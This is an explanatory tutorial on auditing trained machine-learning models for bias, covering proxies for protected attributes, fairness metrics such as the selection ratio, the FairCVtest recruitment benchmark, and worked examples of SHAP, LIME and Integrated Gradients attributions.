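# Using local and global explanations to find bias in a trained model: input features and internal representations

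## Protected attributes, proxies, and the two kinds of explanation

A trained machine-learning model can treat groups of people unequally. A hiring model may score women below equally qualified men, or a lending model may turn down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than their repayment records justify. Usually nobody programmed this, and the model learned the pattern from past decisions, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool did. The pattern is spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, so people can't find it just by reading them. Post-hoc explanation methods can help people look for it. They analyse a trained model without changing it, and can show, for instance, which parts of an application lowered a score or what information the model's internal calculations carry.

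### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait such as sex, race, age or disability that should not decide the outcome. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination involving such attributes, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) explains in the context of lending. Disparate treatment means using the attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make the decision. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but produces unequal results across groups.

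Deleting a protected attribute before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, may not stop a model from using it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of hiring from CVs with gender and ethnicity removed, where a model can still use those traits through details that correlate with them, such as location. Such a detail is a proxy, an input that is not a protected attribute but predicts one. A first name predicts sex, and a postcode often predicts race. Some inputs predict little alone but a good deal together, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example.

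The effect of deleting a protected attribute's column depends on how well the remaining inputs predict that attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second classifier to predict the attribute from all the other inputs. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC for gender was 0.93 on the Adult data, census records that researchers use to test income prediction, and 0.998 on a set of chest X-rays. For race in Compas, a data set on reoffending, it was only 0.69. Deleting race from Compas therefore removes quite a lot of information, unlike deleting the gender label from the X-ray data, which removes almost none.

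Reconstructing sex from other inputs helps a model only if it improves the fit to the training labels. Ceccon and colleagues switched a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered data. On Adult, switching a fifth of the high-income women's labels raised the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.08 to 0.21, and switching all of them raised it to 0.55. On Compas, even switching all the favourable labels made no significant difference to the gap. If the other inputs reveal sex, a model can fit the altered labels better by scoring women lower. Otherwise it can't distinguish the group whose labels were altered, so the harm falls on both groups. Adult and Compas differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence for this explanation. But the researchers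 also removed the columns that most revealed sex from Adult, one at a time, and the same altered labels then did less harm.

An input can be a strong proxy for a few people and a poor one on average. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants are women and that 20 CVs, all from women, mention a women's rugby club. The correlation between that line and sex is only about 0.14, yet wherever the line appears it settles the matter. Sharma therefore judges an input by its most revealing value or range of values, and flags it when

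$$\max_X P(Z=1 \mid X) \ge T,$$

where $Z=1$ marks membership of the group and $T$ is a threshold. A single fixed threshold would be lopsided. Requiring 95% certainty demands evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 when the group makes up half of the applicants, and of about 614 when it makes up 3%. Sharma fixes the strength of evidence instead and lets the threshold follow from the group's size. With the ratio held at 19, the threshold for the 3% group drops to about 37%.

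Some proxies are legitimate. Length of credit history predicts age, but it is also relevant to a lending decision. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) separates task-relevant inputs from fairness-sensitive features, meaning inputs through which a protected attribute, rather than merit, affects the prediction. The same input can be partly both, and one has to examine the model to find out how much of each it is, because a table of correlations will not show this.

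### Measuring the disparity

We need to measure a disparity before we can explain it. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a model shortlists 60 of the men and 42 of the women. For each applicant, let $A$ be their sex, with $\hat{y}=1$ if the model shortlists them and $y=1$ if they are truly qualified.

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates, whatever the applicants' qualifications. The gap is

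$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}),$$

which in the example is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09.

Equal opportunity asks for equal selection rates among the qualified, so the comparison is between true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}, y=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}, y=1).$$

If 80 men and 80 women are qualified, and the model shortlists 48 of the men and 36 of the women, the gap between their shortlisting rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

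The selection ratio divides the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's:

$$\frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman})}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A=\text{man})} = \frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70.$$

Du and colleagues express demographic parity this way, with 0.8 as the usual threshold. When they trained a small neural network on the Adult data, it gave women favourable predictions at 0.35 times the rate for men. The ratio in the training data was 0.39, so the network widened the gap a little.

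The 0.8 comes from American employment law. Under guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC (2024), the US regulator of workplace discrimination, still had these guidelines in its regulations. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. For example, if ten men and ten women apply and three men and two women are shortlisted, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman would bring it to 1.

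A Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 called the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from the federal government's own hiring rules. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* uses the same calculation for hiring software and calls the result an "impact ratio".

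These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. If 100 of the 200 men are qualified and only 60 of the 200 women, a flawless model that shortlists exactly the qualified has an equal opportunity gap of zero and a selection ratio of 0.6. This is a mild case of a general result, restated by Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that several of the standard criteria cannot all hold at once when groups differ in how often they truly qualify, so somebody has to choose among them. In hiring, equal opportunity has another drawback, because it assumes the record of who was qualified is correct. If the people who made that record marked women down, the measure will reflect their bias. Du and colleagues and Ceccon and colleagues both recommend demographic parity for settings like employment, where trustworthy labels are hard to get.

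### Layers and representations

A neural network turns an input into a prediction in stages, and each stage is a layer. A CV enters as a list of numbers: years of experience, say, and a 1 or 0 for each of many words. The first layer forms a large number of weighted sums of that list, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and hands a new list of numbers to the next layer, which does the same again. The list that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. Du and colleagues write the whole network as

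$$f(x) = c(h(x)),$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ at some chosen layer and $c$ is everything after it.

Training adjusts the weights until the final predictions come close to the training labels, but nobody decides what the intermediate numbers should represent. One of them may be high for most women's CVs and low for most men's because its weighted sum combines first names, colleges and sports clubs. The later layers then receive something close to the sex column that the developers deleted.

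### Discrimination via input and discrimination via representation

Du and colleagues divide discriminatory predictions into two classes. In discrimination via input, one can trace the prediction to particular inputs, as when a loan model gives low ratings to people in certain ZIP codes and the ZIP code is a proxy for race. When one can't find such inputs and has to examine what the network's layers encode, the problem is discrimination via representation.

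Their reason for the second class is practical. In an image, each input is a pixel, and no single pixel means "female". A network can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, though ophthalmologists can find no cue to it there. Tracing bias to the input is nearly impossible in such a case, because even a perfect map of the important pixels would show an expert nothing recognisable. Data with tens of thousands of inputs raises a different difficulty, since each input may carry a little information about race and none stands out. Raw text can pose the same problem, and one of their examples is a credit-scoring network that takes free text as input and encodes demographic information about the writers in its layers.

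(Their survey also covers a separate problem, unequal accuracy. In one test of commercial systems that classify faces by gender, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Comparing accuracy group by group is enough to find that.)

Input features and internal representations are better understood as two places to look for bias than as two separate causes of it. A first name affects a score only through the network's layers, and anything a layer encodes about sex came from the inputs. A CV model may well have a few obvious proxies for sex among its inputs and an internal direction that combines them with many weaker ones.

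Local attribution suits discrimination via input because it divides one prediction among the inputs that produced it. For a rejected loan application, it might assign most of the negative score to the ZIP code and a little to income. A global explanation describes what the model as a whole has learned, and Du and colleagues apply it to representations in two stages. They first test whether a layer has captured a protected attribute, then how much that attribute contributes to the prediction. Their example is an image classifier for doctors that had picked up gender. They expect combinations of neurons, the units of a layer, to reveal more about fairness than single neurons, since a network may build up a concept like race from many small visual cues.

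Writers on explanation use "global" in two senses. Many mean average feature importance, which is found by computing local attributions for thousands of cases, averaging their sizes, and ranking the inputs. This describes the whole model, but still in terms of its inputs, so it is no more help with a retina photograph than a single attribution would be. Du and colleagues mean an account of what the layers have learned, which is how "global explanation" is used here.

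### The order of an audit

An audit for bias can start with cheap measurements on the model's outputs and move inwards.

1. Measure the disparity, using the selection ratio or one of the gaps above. This takes group labels for the people in the audit sample, even though the model never received any. Lenders seldom have them and often estimate race from surname and address, which, as Sharma notes, adds error and bias of its own.
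2. Attribute the disparity to inputs. Local attributions for many applicants yield a list of suspects.
3. Test the suspects. Change one suspected input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score moves. This is a counterfactual edit.
4. Probe the layers. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict the protected attribute from a layer's representation. If it succeeds on people it was not trained on, the layer encodes the attribute.
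5. Test for use. An attribute can be encoded in a layer and have no effect on the output. It is used only if the prediction depends on it, and to find that out one has to measure how the prediction responds when the representation changes.

The third step is needed because researchers disagree about how much the second can prove. Du and colleagues hold that if surname and ZIP code contribute most to a loan model's prediction, one can assert that the model discriminates by race. Deck, Schoemäcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* that even an attribution that highlights gender or race itself is little evidence about fairness, since such features are entangled with proxies and their meaning depends on the setting. The more cautious view is safer for an auditor, who can treat a high attribution as a reason to run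 an experiment.

A good result at the first step also doesn't rule out unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. The selection rates are equal, and the difference in treatment appears only in the explanations. That difference could change the outcome for an applicant with more debt.

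## The recruitment model used as the example

In 2014 Amazon formed a team to write software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the work. The team trained its models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models marked CVs down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for a degree from either of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but could not be sure that the models would not use other terms to sort applicants. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute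 that they had looked at its recommendations.

Companies usually keep their recruiting models and the data behind them private, so outsiders can't study them directly. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a public substitute called FairCVtest. It consists of artificial CVs, scores for those CVs, and neural networks that learn to predict the scores. Some of the scores were deliberately biased. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) added short biographies to the CVs and enlarged the network.

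### The profiles and their scores

The data set holds 24,000 profiles, divided equally between men and women and among three ethnic groups. Seven numbers describe each applicant's competencies: education, availability, previous experience, whether the applicant has a letter of recommendation, and proficiency in three languages. Each profile also has a real face photograph and a real short biography.

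The photographs come from DiveFace, which Morales, Fierrez and colleagues assembled from Flickr pictures (*SensitiveNets*, 2019). DiveFace sorts people into three very broad ethnic groups. One group combines people of Sub-Saharan African and Indian descent, and the researchers concede that three categories can't represent the world's thousands of ethnic groups. The biographies come from the web. Each belongs to someone of the same sex as the person in the photograph, and Peña and colleagues removed its first sentence, which gives the name and occupation. Each profile therefore combines one real person's photograph, another's biography and a set of invented qualifications.

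An applicant's merit score is

$$T = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i x_i + \alpha_s S.$$

The $x_i$ are the competencies, and the weights $\alpha_i$ follow the advice of a recruitment expert. The suitability $S$ is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on which of four sectors the applicant works in, such as health care or education. The term $\beta$ is a little random noise, so two applicants with identical merits may get slightly different scores. Neither sex nor ethnicity appears in the formula, and women make up half of each sector, so the merit scores should have about the same distribution in every group.

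The researchers then made two altered copies of the scores. In the gender-biased copy, they penalised the women. In the ethnicity-biased copy, they penalised one ethnic group, raised another group's scores by the inverse of the penalty, and left the remaining group's scores unchanged. The altered scores imitate the records of an employer whose assessors marked some people down for reasons unrelated to merit. FairCVtest builds in the same combination of biased labels and good proxies that did so much harm on the Adult data in the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues.

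### The network

The network receives the photograph, the biography and the seven competencies, and never the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

The photograph goes first to ResNet-50, an existing 50-layer network designed for recognising images. This copy was trained to judge whether two photographs show the same person. It turns a face into 2,048 numbers, which an extra layer compresses to 20 so that they do not outnumber the competency inputs too heavily. ResNet-50 was not trained to recognise sex or ethnicity, but telling faces apart involves many of the same features. When Morales and colleagues trained a classifier on ResNet-50's representations of DiveFace photographs, it identified the person's sex 97.7% of the time and ethnic group 98.8%.

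The biography goes through a separate branch. A table of published word vectors, fastText, replaces each word with 300 numbers, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. A recurrent layer of 32 units then processes the words in order, carrying a running summary from one word to the next, and does the same from the end of the text to the beginning. (In a later version, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), replaced this branch with BERT and RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models.)

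The 20 face numbers, the text summary and the seven competencies now form a single list. This list passes through a layer of 40 units and then a layer of 20, and one final unit produces a score between 0 and 1. In the notation $f(x) = c(h(x))$, the 40-unit layer is the earliest $h$ that can combine information from all three sources. This makes it a natural place to look for a representation of sex, and Peña and colleagues trained their probes there.

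Training uses 19,200 of the profiles and minimises the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and given scores. The network can therefore fit the gender-biased scores better if it infers which applicants are women.

The biography also has a legitimate use. Suitability counts towards the score but is not an input, so the network has to infer it from the description of the applicant's work, which is in the same text as "she" or "he". The merit formula does not depend on the applicant's face, so the photograph has no legitimate use.

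### The Neutral, Biased and Agnostic scenarios

Peña and colleagues trained the network under three sets of conditions.

| Scenario | Training scores | Face numbers | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Merit scores | Original | Original |
| Biased | Gender-biased or ethnicity-biased | Original | Original |
| Agnostic | Gender-biased or ethnicity-biased | After SensitiveNets | Names, pronouns and other explicit signs of sex removed |

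The Neutral and Biased networks have the same inputs, so a large difference between their shortlists must come from the planted bias. The Agnostic network is trained on the same biased scores as the Biased one, but its inputs contain much less information about who belongs to which group.

SensitiveNets, the method of Morales and colleagues, adds layers after a trained face network and trains them towards two opposing goals. The new layers must keep photographs of the same person close together and those of different people apart, so that face recognition still works. They must also defeat a detector, which is a classifier that predicts sex from the new representation. Each photograph adds the term

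$$\Lambda = \log\bigl(1 + |0.9 - P(\text{male} \mid \varphi(x))|\bigr)$$

to the training loss, where $\varphi(x)$ is the new representation and $P$ is the detector's estimate. The term is zero if the detector gives a 90% chance of "male". For a woman whom the detector correctly gives a 10% chance, it is log 1.8, or about 0.59. The new layers can lower the loss by making every face look male to the detector, which then can't tell men from women. After each round the researchers retrain the detector so that it can find any remaining traces of sex, and the layers have to remove those too. The procedure for ethnicity is the same, with one ethnic group in place of "male".

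To test the result, Morales and colleagues trained new classifiers on the altered representation. These identified sex with 58.8% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) and ethnicity with 55.1% accuracy (guessing gives 33%). Face recognition accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 95.8%. SensitiveNets therefore removes most of the information about sex but leaves a fair amount about ethnicity. It was less effective on photographs from another collection, CelebA, where a classifier could still identify sex 65.7% of the time.

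Scrubbing the biographies also doesn't remove all the information about sex. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), tried nine ways of turning the same biographies into numbers. Their classifiers predicted sex from the scrubbed texts and the competencies with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on the encoding.

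### Measuring the disparity

Peña and colleagues had each network score the 4,800 profiles held out from training and treated the top 1,000 as the shortlist. For ethnicity, the ratio in the table compares the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates.

| Scenario | Women on the shortlist | Selection ratio by sex | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 on the shortlist | Selection ratio by ethnicity |
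|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.1% | 92.68% | 34.2%, 35.0%, 30.8% | 88.00% |
| Biased | 27.1% | 37.17% | 50.8%, 30.4%, 18.8% | 37.01% |
| Agnostic | 47.2% | 89.39% | 36.7%, 32.7%, 30.6% | 83.38% |

The selection ratio for the gender-biased network is easy to work out by hand. About 2,400 of the applicants are men and 2,400 are women. The network shortlists 729 men and 271 women, so

$$\frac{271/2400}{729/2400} = \frac{0.113}{0.304} = 0.372.$$

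A woman is a little over a third as likely as a man to make the shortlist, far below the four-fifths threshold. The group sizes cancel in this ratio because they are equal. With 3,000 men and 1,800 women, one would have to calculate the two selection rates first.

Some imbalance would arise by chance. If 1,000 of the 4,800 applicants were chosen by lottery, the number of women would have a standard deviation of about 14 around the expected 500. The Biased network selected 229 fewer women than expected, far more than chance would explain. The Neutral network selected 19 fewer, which is unremarkable. The Agnostic network selected 28 fewer, so it may retain a slight bias, though its difference from the Neutral network is too small to mean much.

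The first version of FairCVtest, which had no biographies, isolates the effect of the photograph. Peña and colleagues trained several networks on gender-biased scores and looked at the top 100 applicants. Women took 50 of the 100 places when the input was only the competencies, 23 when the researchers added the photograph, and 13 when they added the applicant's sex instead. Deleting the sex column therefore worked only when no other input revealed sex, and it largely failed when the photograph was included.

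A selection ratio depends on how long the shortlist is. To compare the scores without choosing a cutoff, Peña and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(P \parallel Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)},$$

where $P(s)$ is the share of men with score $s$ and $Q(s)$ is the share of women. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For sex it was 0.019 in the Neutral scenario and 0.320 in the Biased one.

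If men's and women's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.320 (with natural logarithms) would mean that their averages were 0.8 standard deviations apart. The selection ratio would then be about 0.32 for a shortlist of 1,000, close to the 0.37 that the researchers measured, but only about 0.13 for a shortlist of 100. Because the same scores can do much more harm when the shortlist is shorter, an auditor should use the employer's cutoff.

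For ethnicity, the divergence averaged over the three pairs of groups rose from 0.023 in the Neutral scenario to 0.178 in the Biased one, where it reached 0.317 between Groups 1 and 3. Judging from the shortlists, the researchers seem to have raised Group 1's training scores and penalised Group 3. If so, Group 2 kept its correct scores, yet its share of the shortlist fell from 35.0% to 30.4%, and its selection rate was 0.60 times that of Group 1. The shortlist has a fixed number of places, so a bonus for one group leaves fewer places for the others.

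In the Agnostic scenario the average divergence for ethnicity was 0.061, still above the Neutral level. Peña and colleagues attribute the remaining divergence to the competencies, which they believe act as a weak proxy for ethnicity. Their earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because a network trained on ethnicity-biased scores with only the competencies as input gave the three groups 32, 34 and 34 of the top 100 places. The face numbers are at least as likely a source, since SensitiveNets leaves so much information about ethnicity in them. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because the competencies included eight languages in the first version and three in the second.

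These measurements have to come before any explanation of the network, because the Neutral and Biased networks both receive photographs and pronouns, and an attribution method might give those inputs some weight in either network. An auditor with only the attributions could mistake a harmless network for a discriminatory one. The shortlists also indicate how large an effect the explanation has to account for.

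### Why researchers plant a bias

Every applicant in FairCVtest has a merit score, so researchers can count a network's mistakes, which a selection ratio alone does not show. Real hiring records don't allow this count, because nobody knows for certain which of the rejected women deserved a better score. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys took the 100 applicants with the best merit scores and checked how many were also in the top 100 of a network trained on gender-biased scores. When the network used fastText and the original biographies, its top 100 included 98% of the men in that group and 41% of the women. With scrubbed biographies, it included 84% of the men and 65% of the women.

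Researchers can also check an explanation against the known cause. The gender penalty depends only on sex, so a sound method should trace the disparity in the Biased network to inputs or representations that carry information about sex, and it should find no comparable effect in the Neutral network. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) lets users set the amount of bias in the training scores and see how an applicant's result changes. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) provides another data set with both fair and biased labels, in which the biased labels come from decision makers who were biased against men.

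FairCVtest is simpler than real hiring data. It treats its merit formula as correct, which avoids one of the hardest problems in an audit. In a real workforce, people who have taken time off to raise children may have less experience and be less available, and an employer has to decide how much each should count. The planted bias is also only in the scores, but Peña and colleagues point out that unbalanced data and the choice of inputs can create bias too.

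A method that misses a bias this simple is unlikely to do better on real CVs. Even one that finds it may do poorly there, because real CVs, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn, are noisier and contain a wider, less predictable range of proxies for sex. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms. According to Dastin, those models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so an auditor would have had to separate the bias against women from many ordinary errors.

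## How attribution methods divide a score among its inputs

An auditor needs a local attribution method to find the inputs behind a disparity. The three best known are Shapley values (usually computed with a family of methods called SHAP), LIME and Integrated Gradients. All three compare the applicant with versions of the same applicant whose inputs have been altered, but each alters them differently.

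An invented scorer is small enough to check by hand. It takes three inputs from a CV, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: relevant experience ($E$), a letter of recommendation ($R$), and a word such as "women's" ($W$). The score is

$$f = 0.2 + 0.4E + 0.3R - 0.2W - 0.1EW.$$

The word lowers any applicant's score by 0.2, and the last term lowers it by another 0.1 if the applicant also has experience. A candidate with all three inputs gets a score of 0.6, and a blank CV gets 0.2. An attribution method has to divide the difference of 0.4 among the three inputs. The last term makes this hard because it depends on both experience and the word.

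### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the change in profit when that person arrives, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive. In a model explanation, the inputs replace the employees and the score replaces the profit.

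For the invented scorer, we start from the blank CV and add the candidate's three inputs one at a time. The recommendation always adds 0.3. Experience adds 0.4 if it comes before the word and 0.3 if it comes after. The word subtracts 0.2 if it comes before experience and 0.3 if it comes after. Experience comes before the word in three of the six possible orders, so the averages are 0.35 for experience, 0.30 for the recommendation and −0.25 for the word, which add up to 0.4.

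The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ have the candidate's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the word this gives

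$$\phi_W = \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.3) = -0.25,$$

where the four terms are for nothing, experience alone, the recommendation alone, and both coming before it.

Let $v$ be a function that gives the model's score for each subset of the inputs. Shapley values are the only way to divide the score that satisfies four properties. The shares add up to the difference between the score with all inputs and the score with none, an input that never changes $v$ gets zero, two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two such functions are the sums of their shares. Most models can't run with an input missing, so whoever computes the values has to define $v$ by choosing what replaces an absent input, and different choices can give different Shapley values for the same score.

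Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats absent inputs as unknown and defines $v(S)$ as the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of present and absent inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 8 for the invented scorer but more than a billion for 30 inputs. Their Kernel SHAP method scores only a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. It needs only scores from the model, so an auditor can use it on a vendor's software without access to the internals.

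Faster methods use the model's structure. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, if values for absent inputs are drawn from the whole population, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the input's difference from its average. Tree SHAP uses the branches of decision trees and can compute exact values quickly. Deep SHAP passes credit backwards through a neural network layer by layer, but only approximates the Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that Deep SHAP's result can depend on the order in which the network does a calculation. For example, if the output is the product of three inputs that all equal 1, and their reference values are all 0, each input should get a third of the credit. Deep SHAP gives the third input half if the network multiplies the other two first. Anderson and Visweswaran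 (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, used Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, Tree SHAP for tree models and Deep SHAP for neural networks in a fairness study of medical and criminal justice models.

An auditor can also reduce the computation by grouping inputs. The FairCVtest network receives thousands of numbers, but an auditor could treat the photograph, the biography and each of the seven competencies as one player. With nine players, each applicant and reference would require 512 evaluations.

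### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Break the case into pieces that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing pieces at random, and get the model's score for each copy.
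3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using at most $K$ pieces. Its coefficients are the explanation.

If $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of pieces it keeps, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the linear model, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall.

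If LIME uses all eight versions of the candidate's CV and $\sigma$ is so large that they count equally, the coefficients are 0.35, 0.30 and −0.25. These equal the Shapley values, although the linear model predicts 0.625 for the candidate instead of 0.6. With a very small $\sigma$, only the versions that lack a single piece matter much, and the coefficients approach 0.30, 0.30 and −0.30. The word's penalty therefore depends on the user's choice of $\sigma$. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and Kernel SHAP is essentially LIME with the weights that yield Shapley values.

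The limit $K$ keeps explanations short, but it can hide a proxy in a fairness audit. With equal weights and $K=2$, LIME would keep experience and the recommendation and drop the word, because its coefficient is the smallest. A real CV has hundreds of words, so a weak proxy could easily fall below the cutoff.

LIME has been most persuasive on text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME revealed a problem that this accuracy figure did not. Its explanation for one post gave much of the weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

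LIME also needs only the model's scores. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. LIME can't explain some behaviour, however many copies it uses. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal the reason, because every remaining patch is sepia.

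### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input. The gradient at the candidate's inputs is easy to obtain, because neural network software already computes gradients for training, but it fails as an explanation where the score has levelled off. If a score rises with experience up to ten years and then stays flat, the gradient for experience is zero for someone with fifteen years, even though experience raised that person's score considerably.

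Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from a reference input $x'$ to the case $x$. For each input,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by $x - x'$. For the invented scorer, all three inputs rise together from 0 to 1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the gradient is $0.4 - 0.1\alpha$ for experience, 0.3 for the recommendation and $-0.2 - 0.1\alpha$ for the word. The averages are 0.35, 0.30 and −0.25.

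These match the Shapley values, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values often disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with inputs 5 and 1 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46, and neither division is clearly wrong.

A difference that matters more for CVs arises when inputs can only be 0 or 1. If we replace the last term of the scorer with $-0.1E^2W$, every real CV gets the same score as before, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, and the Shapley values stay the same. But Integrated Gradients uses the scorer's gradients at values between 0 and 1, where the two formulas differ, and it now gives experience 0.33 and the word −0.23. An auditor who uses Integrated Gradients on yes-or-no inputs should check the results against Shapley values.

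The attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference's. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and taking more steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought it within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each computation covers all the inputs at once, so the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients was the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved uniqueness under different sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

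### Tables, text and images

| Method | What it needs | Cost for one prediction | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Scores only | $2^n$ evaluations per reference | Tables with few inputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores only | A sample of the combinations | Tables, with any model |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | Low | Tables, with tree models |
| LIME | Scores only | Thousands of evaluations | Words or image patches, with any model |
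| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Often 20 to 300 gradient computations | Text and images, with neural networks |

Shapley values work well on tabular data because the columns are usually few and already meaningful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for this kind of data. Integrated Gradients is no use for ensembles of decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

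A neural network receives text as vectors, with hundreds of numbers for each word. Integrated Gradients gives each number its own attribution, and the sum of these is the word's total. In principle this works for the biographies in FairCVtest. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, far too many for exact Shapley values, so the practical choices are Integrated Gradients on the pixels or LIME on patches. Neither method avoids the problem with the retina photographs.

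### Choosing the reference input

So far the reference has been a blank CV. Suppose the auditor instead compares the candidate with a CV that has the word but neither experience nor a recommendation. This reference scores 0, so the difference to explain is now 0.6. Experience and the recommendation each add 0.3 in every order, and the word adds nothing because both CVs contain it.

| Reference | Its score | $E$ | $R$ | $W$ | Total |
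|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank CV | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| Word only | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Experience and recommendation, no word | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

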